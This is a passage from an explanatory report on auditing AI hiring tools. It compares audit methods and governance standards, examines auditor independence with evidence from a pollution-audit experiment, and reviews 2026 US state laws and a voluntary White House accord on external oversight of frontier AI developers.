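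The method also does not specify how close to equal a system's performance must be across groups. Until someone sets that threshold, a principle such as non-discrimination has the same problem as the claim "the tool is fair". Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that they roughly followed the method's stages.

Lam and colleagues derived their criteria from New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144. There are 14 main criteria in three parts:

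- **Disparate impact**, meaning different outcomes for different groups. Eight criteria cover the definition of the tool, the data, the groups, the outcome that counts as positive, and the calculations. The company has to justify choices such as measuring who gets an interview instead of who gets hired.
- **Governance.** Three criteria require a committee or person who is accountable for these risks, has influence over changes to the product and was already doing the job before the audit began.
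- **Risk assessment.** Three criteria require a recent assessment that identifies risks of bias and rates them from the viewpoints of several affected parties.

The law explicitly requires only the disparate impact analysis. Lam and colleagues added the other parts because they doubt that a company can do this analysis well without knowing its risks or having someone responsible for them.

A tool does not automatically fail these criteria if a group's impact ratio is below 0.8. The company must justify the group's disadvantage, and the auditor judges the evidence. A pass therefore means mainly that the company properly analysed and disclosed the differences, even if they are large. This is consistent with the law, which doesn't require a tool to pass its audit.

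Lam and colleagues' firm has used the method for audits under the law since 2022 and has published some of the reports. Their paper draws on this experience, but they don't report how many tools passed or whether any employer changed its practices. They warn that companies could study the criteria to game the audit.

Kim and colleagues based their criteria on good practice, drawing on earlier research and their own experience of building AI systems. Their method has four components. A responsibility matrix shows how far each of six groups, from an organisation's leaders to the communities affected, is involved at each stage of the system's life. An interview protocol lists questions for each group. A maturity matrix grades the work from 1 ("Lagging") to 4 ("Industry-Leading"), with separate grades for the process and its outcomes. The fourth component is a report template for turning these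 grades into an overall rating and recommendations.

The lowest grade determines the overall rating. The template has 41 subcategories, each with a process grade and an outcome grade, and a single "Lagging" among the 82 grades means that the system falls short of baseline expectations. Strong work in one area can't offset a failure in another, as it can in Canada's scored questionnaire. But poor record-keeping lowers the rating as much as having no plan for dealing with harm.

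The researchers tried the method on two systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already decommissioned. Leaders had pushed for the project with little evidence that it was feasible, and one interviewee described it as "building something that no one was asking for". At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, and learned that a staff member who used it had no way to find out how it affected people.

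An audit of the models alone would probably have missed these useful findings. But the researchers never collected data, models or documents, so they didn't test the half of the maturity matrix that grades outcomes. They also developed the matrix partly from the first set of interviews, which makes that case a weak test of it.

Six outside experts found the framework broadly sound, though some expected different assessors to make inconsistent judgments. The matrix makes this more likely by using distinctions such as whether a team has consulted "some" or "most" of the relevant people. Criteria this broad may help find problems early, but the employer would need criteria closer to the numerical limits above before relying on a claim about rankings.

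### How narrow audits sounded like broad endorsements

Companies had little reason to commission audits of hiring software in 2020. Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem they couldn't fix and they would lose "plausible deniability". HireVue and pymetrics volunteered for audits anyway, but both audits had narrow scopes.

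ORCAA examined one use of HireVue's product, the ready-made assessments that scored early-career candidates on recorded interviews and games. It interviewed staff and outsiders, including representatives of minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and reviewed documents. According to Brookings, ORCAA did not independently analyse HireVue's data or test the models directly. ORCAA wrote that the audit was not comprehensive, that the use was "not necessarily common or representative", and that it had relied on HireVue's account of its progress in fixing problems.

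ORCAA's first finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue (2021) quoted this finding in its press release and described the audited assessment as a "representative use case". Brookings concluded that HireVue had misrepresented the audit. That criticism seems right about the word "representative", although ORCAA had also written a sentence that was easy to quote without mentioning the audit's limits.

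HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, defended the company's motives in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), saying it wanted to be transparent and ease people's concerns. ORCAA gave HireVue credit for agreeing to an audit that no law required. The audit also led HireVue to change how it handled very short answers. It had been sending them to human reviewers, which affected minority candidates disproportionately, and it began scoring them by algorithm instead. This closed the gap in who went to human review, but ORCAA did not report whether minority candidates did better as a result.

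The press release also announced that HireVue had removed visual analysis from new assessments. HireVue had made this change in early 2020, before the audit, and said that visual data added little once its language analysis had improved. Some older models kept the visual features until their annual review. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) put the removal and the audit in one headline, so a reader could easily have credited the auditors with the change.

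The pymetrics auditors read the source code and tried to trick the system into approving a biased model by feeding it manipulated data about a client's employees, but every attempt failed. They found that the software did not stop a data scientist from releasing an unchecked model, but judged a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist to be reasonable safeguards.

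The auditors passed pymetrics, subject to stated limits. They checked whether its process followed the company's interpretation of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. They did not examine whether the games measured anything useful for a job. A large enough lottery would probably meet the rule too, because it would select every group at about the same rate. Brookings described the audit's limits carefully but still wrote that the process "met a legal bar for non-discrimination", a broader conclusion than the auditors had reached.

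pymetrics' chief executive, Frida Polli, told HR Brew in 2022 that a study of the product's validity was under review for publication. Harver, another hiring-software company, bought pymetrics later that year.

While negotiating the scope, the employer and the developer can reduce the risk of such misreadings by agreeing on the one sentence that the developer may quote in public. For the screening tool, it could be: "In a test on one employer's 2025 applications for office jobs, version 4.2 met that employer's limits on differences by sex, ethnicity and career breaks."

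## The main standards and frameworks compared

The developer will probably want to put more on its website than that one sentence. "Certified to ISO/IEC 42001" is a common addition, and so is a claim to follow some well-known framework. The employer can't judge such a claim without knowing what the document covers. The main documents cover four different things:

- **An organisation's management.** ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, is the main example.
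- **A process for handling risk.** Examples are NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), ISO/IEC 23894 and the model-risk guidance for US banks.
- **A product.** IEEE 7003 covers how a team deals with bias in a particular system. Some of the standards being written for the EU AI Act cover properties such as accuracy.
- **The auditor's own conduct.** ISAE 3000 applies to practitioners who give assurance, and ISO/IEC 42006 to bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

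These documents cannot replace one another. A developer's records can be excellent even if the tool they describe is poor, and a start-up can build a good tool without written policies. An auditor can follow ISAE 3000 and correctly report that a tool meets a claim, even if the claim is weak.

### The NIST framework

The framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful biases managed. It lists 72 outcomes for organisations to aim for, grouped under four functions.

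Govern applies to the whole organisation and covers policies, training, responsibilities and suppliers. An organisation can apply the other three functions to one system at a time. Under Map, the employer would write down what the screening tool is for, whom it affects and how much risk is tolerable. Under Measure, it would choose metrics and test the tool, with help from people who did not build it. Under Manage, it would decide whether to go ahead, deal with the biggest risks first and make sure someone can switch the tool off.

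Fairness comes under the Measure function, which EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from a US privacy group, describes as a call for regular testing of fairness, validity, safety and several other properties. But NIST doesn't tell the employer which groups to compare or how large a difference is acceptable, and each organisation sets its own risk tolerance.

In July 2024 NIST added a companion profile for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. It covers 12 risks, including confident false statements, harmful bias and overreliance on a system. It suggests actions for each risk, more than 200 in all, and links them to the framework's outcomes. The profile would matter little for the screening tool as described so far, which only scores and ranks, unless the developer added a language model to summarise CVs, because the summary could invent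 or omit a qualification.

The framework is voluntary, but it can have legal effects. Under Texas's 2025 AI law, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially complies with the generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

NIST is also revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026 NIST released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term US agencies have begun to use for AI in general, so the new title doesn't limit the framework to systems that outperform people. The illustration published with the draft shows the same four functions.

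The extent of the deletions matters for an audit of hiring software. They plainly affect Govern 3, which covers workforce diversity. It is less obvious that they should affect Measure 2.11, under which an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. Until NIST settles the text, a contract that mentions the framework should name version 1.0, or the parties may later disagree about whether the developer had to test for bias.

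### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out requirements in clauses 4 to 10, and a certification body can check whether a company meets them. The company decides which of its activities the management system covers (clause 4), and its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (clause 5). It then sets criteria for acceptable risk, plans how to assess risks and impacts, and chooses objectives (clause 6). Clause 7 covers staff, resources and documents. The company carries out its plans under clause 8, checks them through monitoring, internal audits and management reviews under clause 9, and corrects failures under clause 10. ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, has the same structure, so a software company already certified under it can reuse a lot of its work.

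Annex A lists 38 controls, which are specific measures for dealing with the risks:

| Group in Annex A | Controls | Example for the developer of the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns about the tool |
| Resources | 5 | Record which data, software and skills the tool depends on |
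| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on applicants and on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Test each version, monitor it and keep event logs |
| Data | 5 | Record where the past hiring decisions came from and check their quality |
| Information for others | 4 | Tell customers about the tool's limits and about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep the use of AI within its intended purpose |
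| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Agree who is responsible for what |

A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It compares the controls it has chosen with the list and writes a statement of applicability, which explains why it included or left out each one. A buyer should ask for this statement along with the certificate and check the certificate's scope, because it could cover the company's payroll software but not the screening tool.

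### ISO/IEC 23894 and IEEE 7003

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) is guidance that applies ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. An organisation sets the context and its risk criteria, identifies and analyses risks, compares them with the criteria, treats the ones it won't accept, and keeps reviewing the results. The annexes are the most useful part for someone who has managed other risks but is new to AI. They list sources of risk, such as a high level of automation or a lack of transparency, and show where risk management fits into an AI system's life cycle.

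ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. These are normally the organisation's own objectives, so an employer could follow the standard closely and still treat the rejection of an applicant mainly as a legal risk. ISO/IEC 23894 prompts organisations to consider fairness and effects on people, but lets them decide how much weight to give those effects.

IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from the engineers' professional body, deals only with algorithmic bias. A team that follows it keeps a "bias profile", a record of its decisions about bias throughout the system's life. The team identifies who could be affected, checks whether the data represent them, chooses validation data and watches for changes once the system is in use. It also has to state the limits within which the system was designed to work and help users avoid misreading the system's results. For the screening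 tool, this could mean telling recruiters that a high score reflects similarity to past hires rather than ability to do the job.

Of the international standards, this one most directly addresses the employer's worry about discrimination, but it sets no maximum difference between groups. The team has to explain its own choices, but even well-explained choices can be lenient.

### The standards being written for the EU AI Act

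A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support a law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Companies may choose another route, but they then have to show for themselves that they comply.

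The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The programme also includes work on bias. They missed the original deadline of 30 April 2025, and in October 2025 they shortened their procedures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. On 30 October, prEN 18286 on quality management became the first draft to reach public consultation. The delay was one reason EU legislators postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, until 2 December 2027.

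A standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal. Publication by CEN and CENELEC is not enough. A buyer who is told in December 2026 that a tool "meets the harmonised standards" should ask the developer for that citation and, if the developer can't provide it, treat the claim as referring to a draft.

The committee could not adopt the existing international standards unchanged because they differ from the AI Act in focus. The Act covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and applies to each product, while ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 focus on the organisation and its objectives. A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have many of the documents it needs to comply with the Act, but the certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity.

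### Guidance for US banks

For 15 years, people cited SR 11-7, the guidance that US regulators gave banks in 2011, as an example of serious model checking. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new letter, SR 26-2, jointly with two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC.

The core of the method is validation, which generally happens before a bank first uses a model. Validators examine the model's design, including its assumptions and data. They also compare its outputs with actual results, which the regulators call outcomes analysis. The bank then keeps monitoring the model because customers and markets change. The regulators also want "effective challenge" from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. A bank should validate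 the models it buys as well as those it builds, even if the vendor won't share the code.

This is more demanding about testing than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. But the letter has large gaps:

- A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on a user's behalf), because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".
- The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
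- It is not enforceable, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.
- It defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and never mentions bias or fairness.

The exclusion of generative AI, the $30 billion threshold and the disclaimer about criticism are new since 2011, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The companion bulletin, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance issues. Laws against discrimination in lending and hiring still apply, but the model-risk guidance does not mention them.

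In November, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026). It suggests judging a system by what could go wrong and how much freedom it has, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework has 16 components, including permitted uses, human control, testing and vendor risk. But it sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks can therefore use it to see what examiners may ask about, but not to determine which answers would be good enough.

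*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

### The documents side by side

| Document | Issuer | Object examined | Binding? | Numerical threshold | Certificate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
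| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST | How an organisation handles AI risk | Voluntary | None | No official one | Which groups to compare, and what difference is acceptable |
| Generative AI profile | NIST | Risks of generative AI | Voluntary | None | No official one | Ordinary scoring and ranking models |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | An organisation's AI management system | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | None; the company sets its own criteria | Yes, for the organisation | Whether a particular product performs well |
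| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO and IEC | A risk management process | Voluntary | None | No, it is guidance | Requirements an auditor could check |
| IEEE 7003 | IEEE | How a team handles bias in a system | Voluntary | None | Not from the standard itself; IEEE has a separate scheme | Most risks other than bias |
| EU harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC | Products, and how their developers manage quality and risk | Voluntary, but the AI Act is binding | The Act sets no general accuracy level; developers must declare theirs | Hiring-tool developers normally assess themselves | Most of what the deployer does with the product |
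| SR 26-2 | Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC | A bank's models and how it manages them | Not enforceable | None; the bank sets its own | No | Generative and agentic AI, fairness |
| Examiner framework | OCC | A bank's use of AI, mainly generative and agentic | Sets no expectations for banks | None | No | What counts as a good enough result |

### A gap between men and women

In the previous section's ranking, 125 of 1,000 men and 75 of 1,000 women reach the top tenth. The impact ratio is 60%, well below the employer's limit of 80%. Whether anyone would notice this depends on which document they were following.

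Suppose the developer is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The certification auditor would check that the developer had assessed the tool's impact on applicants, tested the tool and dealt with the results according to its own criteria. If the developer had recorded the 60% figure, the auditor might find it while sampling records, but would not run the tool to look for it. If the developer's internal limit were 50%, the result would be within the limit, and the developer would not lose its certificate because of that result alone. The employer would see only the certificate, which would not show women's chances of reaching the top tenth.

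An employer that worked through the NIST framework would be more likely to find the problem, because it would identify women as an affected group under Map and test for bias under Measure 2.11. It could still miss the problem by measuring at the wrong point. In the top half of the same ranking, the ratio is 89%, but the employer's recruiters read only the top tenth. An employer that recorded the 89% figure could truthfully say that it had evaluated fairness and documented the result.

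Now suppose that the employer is a bank and validates the tool under SR 26-2. The tool counts as a model, but the bank might class it as immaterial, since a bad hiring tool barely moves a bank's finances. In that case it may do little more than monitor the tool. If it does a full validation, outcomes analysis could reveal something that the other two methods would probably miss. Suppose the developer predicts that 70% of people with a certain score will pass their probation. The bank hires 300 people with that score, and the results are as follows:

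| Group | Hired | Passed probation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| Women | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Everyone | 300 | 210 | 70% |

The prediction is exactly right overall. Only the split by sex suggests that the tool scores women too low, since women do better than men with the same score. SR 26-2 does not call for this split. The evidence would also arrive months after the bank started using the tool, and it would not cover the women whom the tool ranked too low to be hired.

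The employer would find the 60% figure most directly by testing its own applications against its own limit, as proposed in the last section. The frameworks can make it more likely that someone runs this test and acts on the result.

### Whether standards should set a pass mark

The table's threshold column contains no numbers, so buyers may find it hard to compare two companies that follow the same standard. A company that sets its own limit also has an incentive to choose one it already meets.

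The usual reply is that acceptable limits depend on the use. An error rate of 2% would be excellent for ranking job applications but intolerable for software that decides when a train should brake. The bank regulators similarly argue in SR 26-2 that practices that suit one bank may be ineffective at another, and that even similar models can carry different risks. A fixed limit can also do harm, because developers can tune a product until it just passes, and a ratio based on a handful of applicants varies a lot by chance.

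One number can't serve every use, which is a reason to set limits for each use. It doesn't explain why a company should be able to follow a standard without telling its customers what limit it chose. A process standard could require the company to fix its limits before testing and disclose them to anyone who relies on the result. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to set risk criteria, but not to disclose them.

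Letting organisations set their own limits is easier to defend for financial losses than for discrimination. A bank that tolerates a poor credit model loses money on bad loans, so it has some reason to be strict. An employer hardly notices when a model screens out a good applicant, and the harm falls mainly on the applicant. A regulator or legislature therefore has a better claim to set the limit for discrimination. The four-fifths rule shows that authorities can do this for a single use, although such a number can be rough.

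### Which combination to choose

A small employer that is buying the screening tool should use NIST's Map and Manage functions as a free checklist for its risk register, and spend its money on testing the tool with its own job applications rather than on getting a certificate. It can ask the developer for the statement of applicability if the developer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and for a bias profile if the developer says it follows IEEE 7003. A developer that has done the work can send these quickly. Even without either document, the employer can go ahead if the tool does well in the test, but it should then insist on a new test whenever the model changes.

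The software vendor should also start with the product test, and repeat it for each version that changes the rankings. IEEE 7003 is a sensible guide to the work around that test. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth paying for once large customers keep sending questionnaires about how the company governs AI, since it covers many of their questions. ISO/IEC 23894 is useful mainly to a vendor that has no risk method yet. A vendor that sells in the EU should also compare its procedures with the European quality management standard now, because waiting until the standard is listed in the Official Journal could leave it little time before December 2027.

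A bank should validate the tool under SR 26-2 even if it looks financially immaterial, and should also break down the results by sex and ethnicity, which the guidance leaves out. If the vendor has built in a language model, the bank can use the OCC's examiner framework and NIST's generative AI profile for that part. A small state-supervised bank will probably get more from the state examiners' questions than from SR 26-2, which was written with much larger banks in mind. The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is useful evidence about the vendor, but any bank using the tool still has to validate the model.

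## Choosing an auditor and keeping it independent

The employer can choose the developer's internal auditors, a consultancy, an accountancy firm or a specialist evaluator. The table shows what is typical of each, though individual firms differ a lot.

| Auditor | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Knows the product and the company, but may lack testing skills | Widest: code, staff and incident records | Weakest, because the company employs the team | Salaries every year, but little extra for each audit |
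| Consultancy | Often good at setting up processes; technical skill varies | Often wide, because the client wants its help | Poor if it also advised on the product | Daily fees that grow with the project |
| Accountancy firm | Good at judging evidence and controls; may need outside experts on models | Set by the contract; the firm should decline if it is too narrow | Professional rules, with a licensing body behind them | Usually high, especially for reasonable assurance |
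| Specialist evaluator | Good at testing models; may know less about formal assurance | Ranges from queries alone to full inspection | Separate from the developer, but a small firm may depend on a few clients | Moderate for one narrow test, and higher for a broad one |

A specialist evaluator suits the screening tool best, because checking the two limits on group differences is mostly statistical work. An accountancy firm makes more sense if a regulator or investor will rely on the report. A consultancy can help the developer organise its records, but it should not then audit them.

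A large audit may need more than one kind of expert. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence, but neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance.

Formal qualifications don't help the employer much yet. In most places anyone can offer to audit an AI system, whereas an accountant needs a licence to sign an audit of a company's accounts. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that certify management systems, so it is not evidence that a firm can test a ranking tool. The employer will learn more by finding out who would do the work and reading reports they have already written.

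### Internal audit

Schuett (2023), in *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function*, describes internal audit as a team that continually assesses a company's risk management, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Its work is separate from the testing that engineers do on their own product. Schuett argues that such a team would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers someone to contact. The paper is about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, but reporting directly to the board matters just as much at a small software company.

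Suppose an internal auditor finds that the developer skipped the career-break test for version 4.2. If the auditor reports to the head of product, who has promised customers a release date, the head of product may not pass the finding on. If the auditor reports to the board, the head of product has to explain the missing test to the directors. The board should also control the chief auditor's pay and dismissal, because an auditor whose bonus depends on the head of product has a reason to keep quiet.

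A developer with 30 employees can't afford a separate team, but it could have an engineer from another product repeat the tests and send the results to a director who has no role in sales. This is a cheap way to catch honest mistakes, and an outside auditor can later start from the engineer's records. But the employer shouldn't treat the results as independent evidence, because everyone involved gains if the tool sells.

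### When the auditee chooses and pays

In a voluntary audit, the developer usually picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. A firm that writes a harsh report may lose the client. This can affect the result even when the auditor is honest. If the decision is close, the auditor may accept a doubtful explanation or a smaller sample than it wanted.

A hypothetical example shows how strong an auditor's financial incentive to pass a tool can be. The auditor makes a profit of $40,000 on each annual audit and expects four more from the same developer, but only if the tool passes, so failing it would cost the auditor $160,000. If the auditor passes a tool that should fail and someone finds out, it will lose $1 million in future business. With a 2% chance of discovery, the expected cost of a false pass is $20,000, one-eighth of the cost of failing the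 tool.

Now suppose that another firm repeats a fifth of all audits and always notices a false pass. The auditor's expected cost of giving a false pass rises to at least $200,000, which is more than the $160,000 it risks by failing the tool, so honesty costs it less. Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer would also help, because the auditor would no longer risk that $160,000.

An auditor's concern for its reputation should also restrain it. But developers choose the auditors, and some may prefer a firm known for being easy to work with.

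It is better if the employer pays for the audit, since the employer suffers when the tool ranks good candidates low. But an employer that has already announced the tool, or fears discrimination claims, would also like a clean report. Applicants have the most to lose from a lenient audit but no say in who does it.

Rules on conflicts of interest usually ban particular ties. In New York City, for example, someone can't carry out the required bias audit of a hiring tool if they helped to develop or distribute it, work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a direct financial interest in either. These bans remove the most obvious conflicts, but the auditor still depends on the client for next year's work.

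### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an annual environmental audit. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed the rules for them:

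- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, and no money from the plant.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (air pollution such as soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false reading is most useful to a plant.

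The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that audited plants in both groups also reported more truthfully under the new rules. They evidently knew how to take accurate readings, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the false reports under the old rules.

The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. This is a modest change relative to how much plants differ from one another, but the worst polluters accounted for most of it. The experiment can't show how much each new rule contributed, because the researchers introduced the rules at the same time.

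### How far the result applies to AI

The same conflict arises when the developer of the screening tool hires an auditor. The Gujarat system would be easiest to copy for audits that a second firm can repeat, such as checks against the limits on group differences. A second firm with the same version of the tool and the same 60,000 applications should get almost the same impact ratios, so a false figure would be easy to spot.

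A group of large employers could therefore set up a pool for hiring tools. Each vendor would pay a fixed fee into it, the pool's staff would choose an auditor at random, and another firm would recalculate one audit in five. The fee has to cover careful work, or the auditors will cut corners.

This system is harder to apply to audits of frontier developers. Two honest experts can disagree about whether a company's safeguards against biological misuse are adequate, so a different answer from a second auditor doesn't prove that the first was lenient. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model in depth. A developer could reasonably object to showing its security arrangements to a firm chosen at random. Central payment would still be possible with only three or four vetted firms, and it would remove part of the conflict of interest.

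The audits in Gujarat were compulsory, and the regulator could punish plants that broke the limits. A software vendor that volunteers for an audit can leave the pool. Better auditing may also not change the product if nobody acts on an honest report.

A pool also gives power to whoever runs it, and a government isn't automatically neutral. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at CAISSI, the US government's centre for AI standards, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Developers don't pay such a body, but political leaders may prefer certain findings.

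### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The screening tool's developer is almost certainly too small to be covered.

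The auditor has to judge whether the company has substantially complied with these main duties:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that the company uses internally
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

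A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The audit therefore does not cover discrimination in hiring, however many applicants it affects.

The auditor must explain any material departures from the rules and, where applicable, recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority.

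The audit mainly checks whether a company does what it has promised. The company writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so it could pass with weak ones. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation. The audit should still make it harder for a company to publish a strict framework and quietly ignore it.

The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. But the company picks the auditor and can replace it a year later. The audit provisions don't limit how many years a firm can audit the same client or require a waiting period before an auditor takes a job with that client.

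Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must generally describe what it removed and why. The report must include the names of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they saw. If the company leaves those parts unredacted, outsiders will be able to see how thorough the audit was.

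Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). For a company with revenue above $500 million, the first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity and lawsuits may worry it more. The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and court cases. That gives a company a reason to fix problems before the audit, but also to press the auditor for softer wording.

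### Registered and designated auditors in California

California has no equivalent annual audit. It adopted two laws in September 2026 that regulate the auditors instead.

AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements for these audits, and the public can report misconduct. The agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer cases to the attorney general.

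A registered auditor may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit. It must also turn down the audit if it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An earlier version of the rule banned jobs with the auditee for 12 months before and after an audit. Under the final rule, an auditor could apparently start negotiating for a job with the auditee as soon as the audit is finished. The broader ban on relationships might cover some of these cases, but it would be harder to enforce than a fixed period.

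Licensed accountants and their firms are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate. This arrangement avoids giving accountants two overlapping sets of rules, but the board will need people who understand AI systems.

The register's effect depends on which audits the law covers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an earlier version that applied only to audits required by a state statute and done by an independent third party. Under that definition, an unregistered firm could still sell a voluntary audit of the screening tool. California's frontier AI law doesn't require an independent audit, as Cooley notes, so the register could open with few audits to cover.

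Under SB 813, the same agency will designate "independent verification organisations" that have shown they can assess AI risks and identify suitable measurements and methods, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must take steps to select and regulate them by 1 January 2028. It must also convene working groups on standards and procedures, and each designated organisation will report annually to the agency and the legislature.

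Under the original bill, if a certified product injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The summary of the final law contains no such presumption. Without it, developers have less reason to seek verification, but they also have less reason to look for the most lenient verifier, which would have been a serious danger given how much protection the original bill offered.

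### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
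2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The second and fourth layers come close to the kind of internal audit that Schuett recommends. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

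*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so an auditor could start a month before its client has settled the standards for the controls. If the client asked the auditor to help write those standards, the auditor would then be judging its own work.

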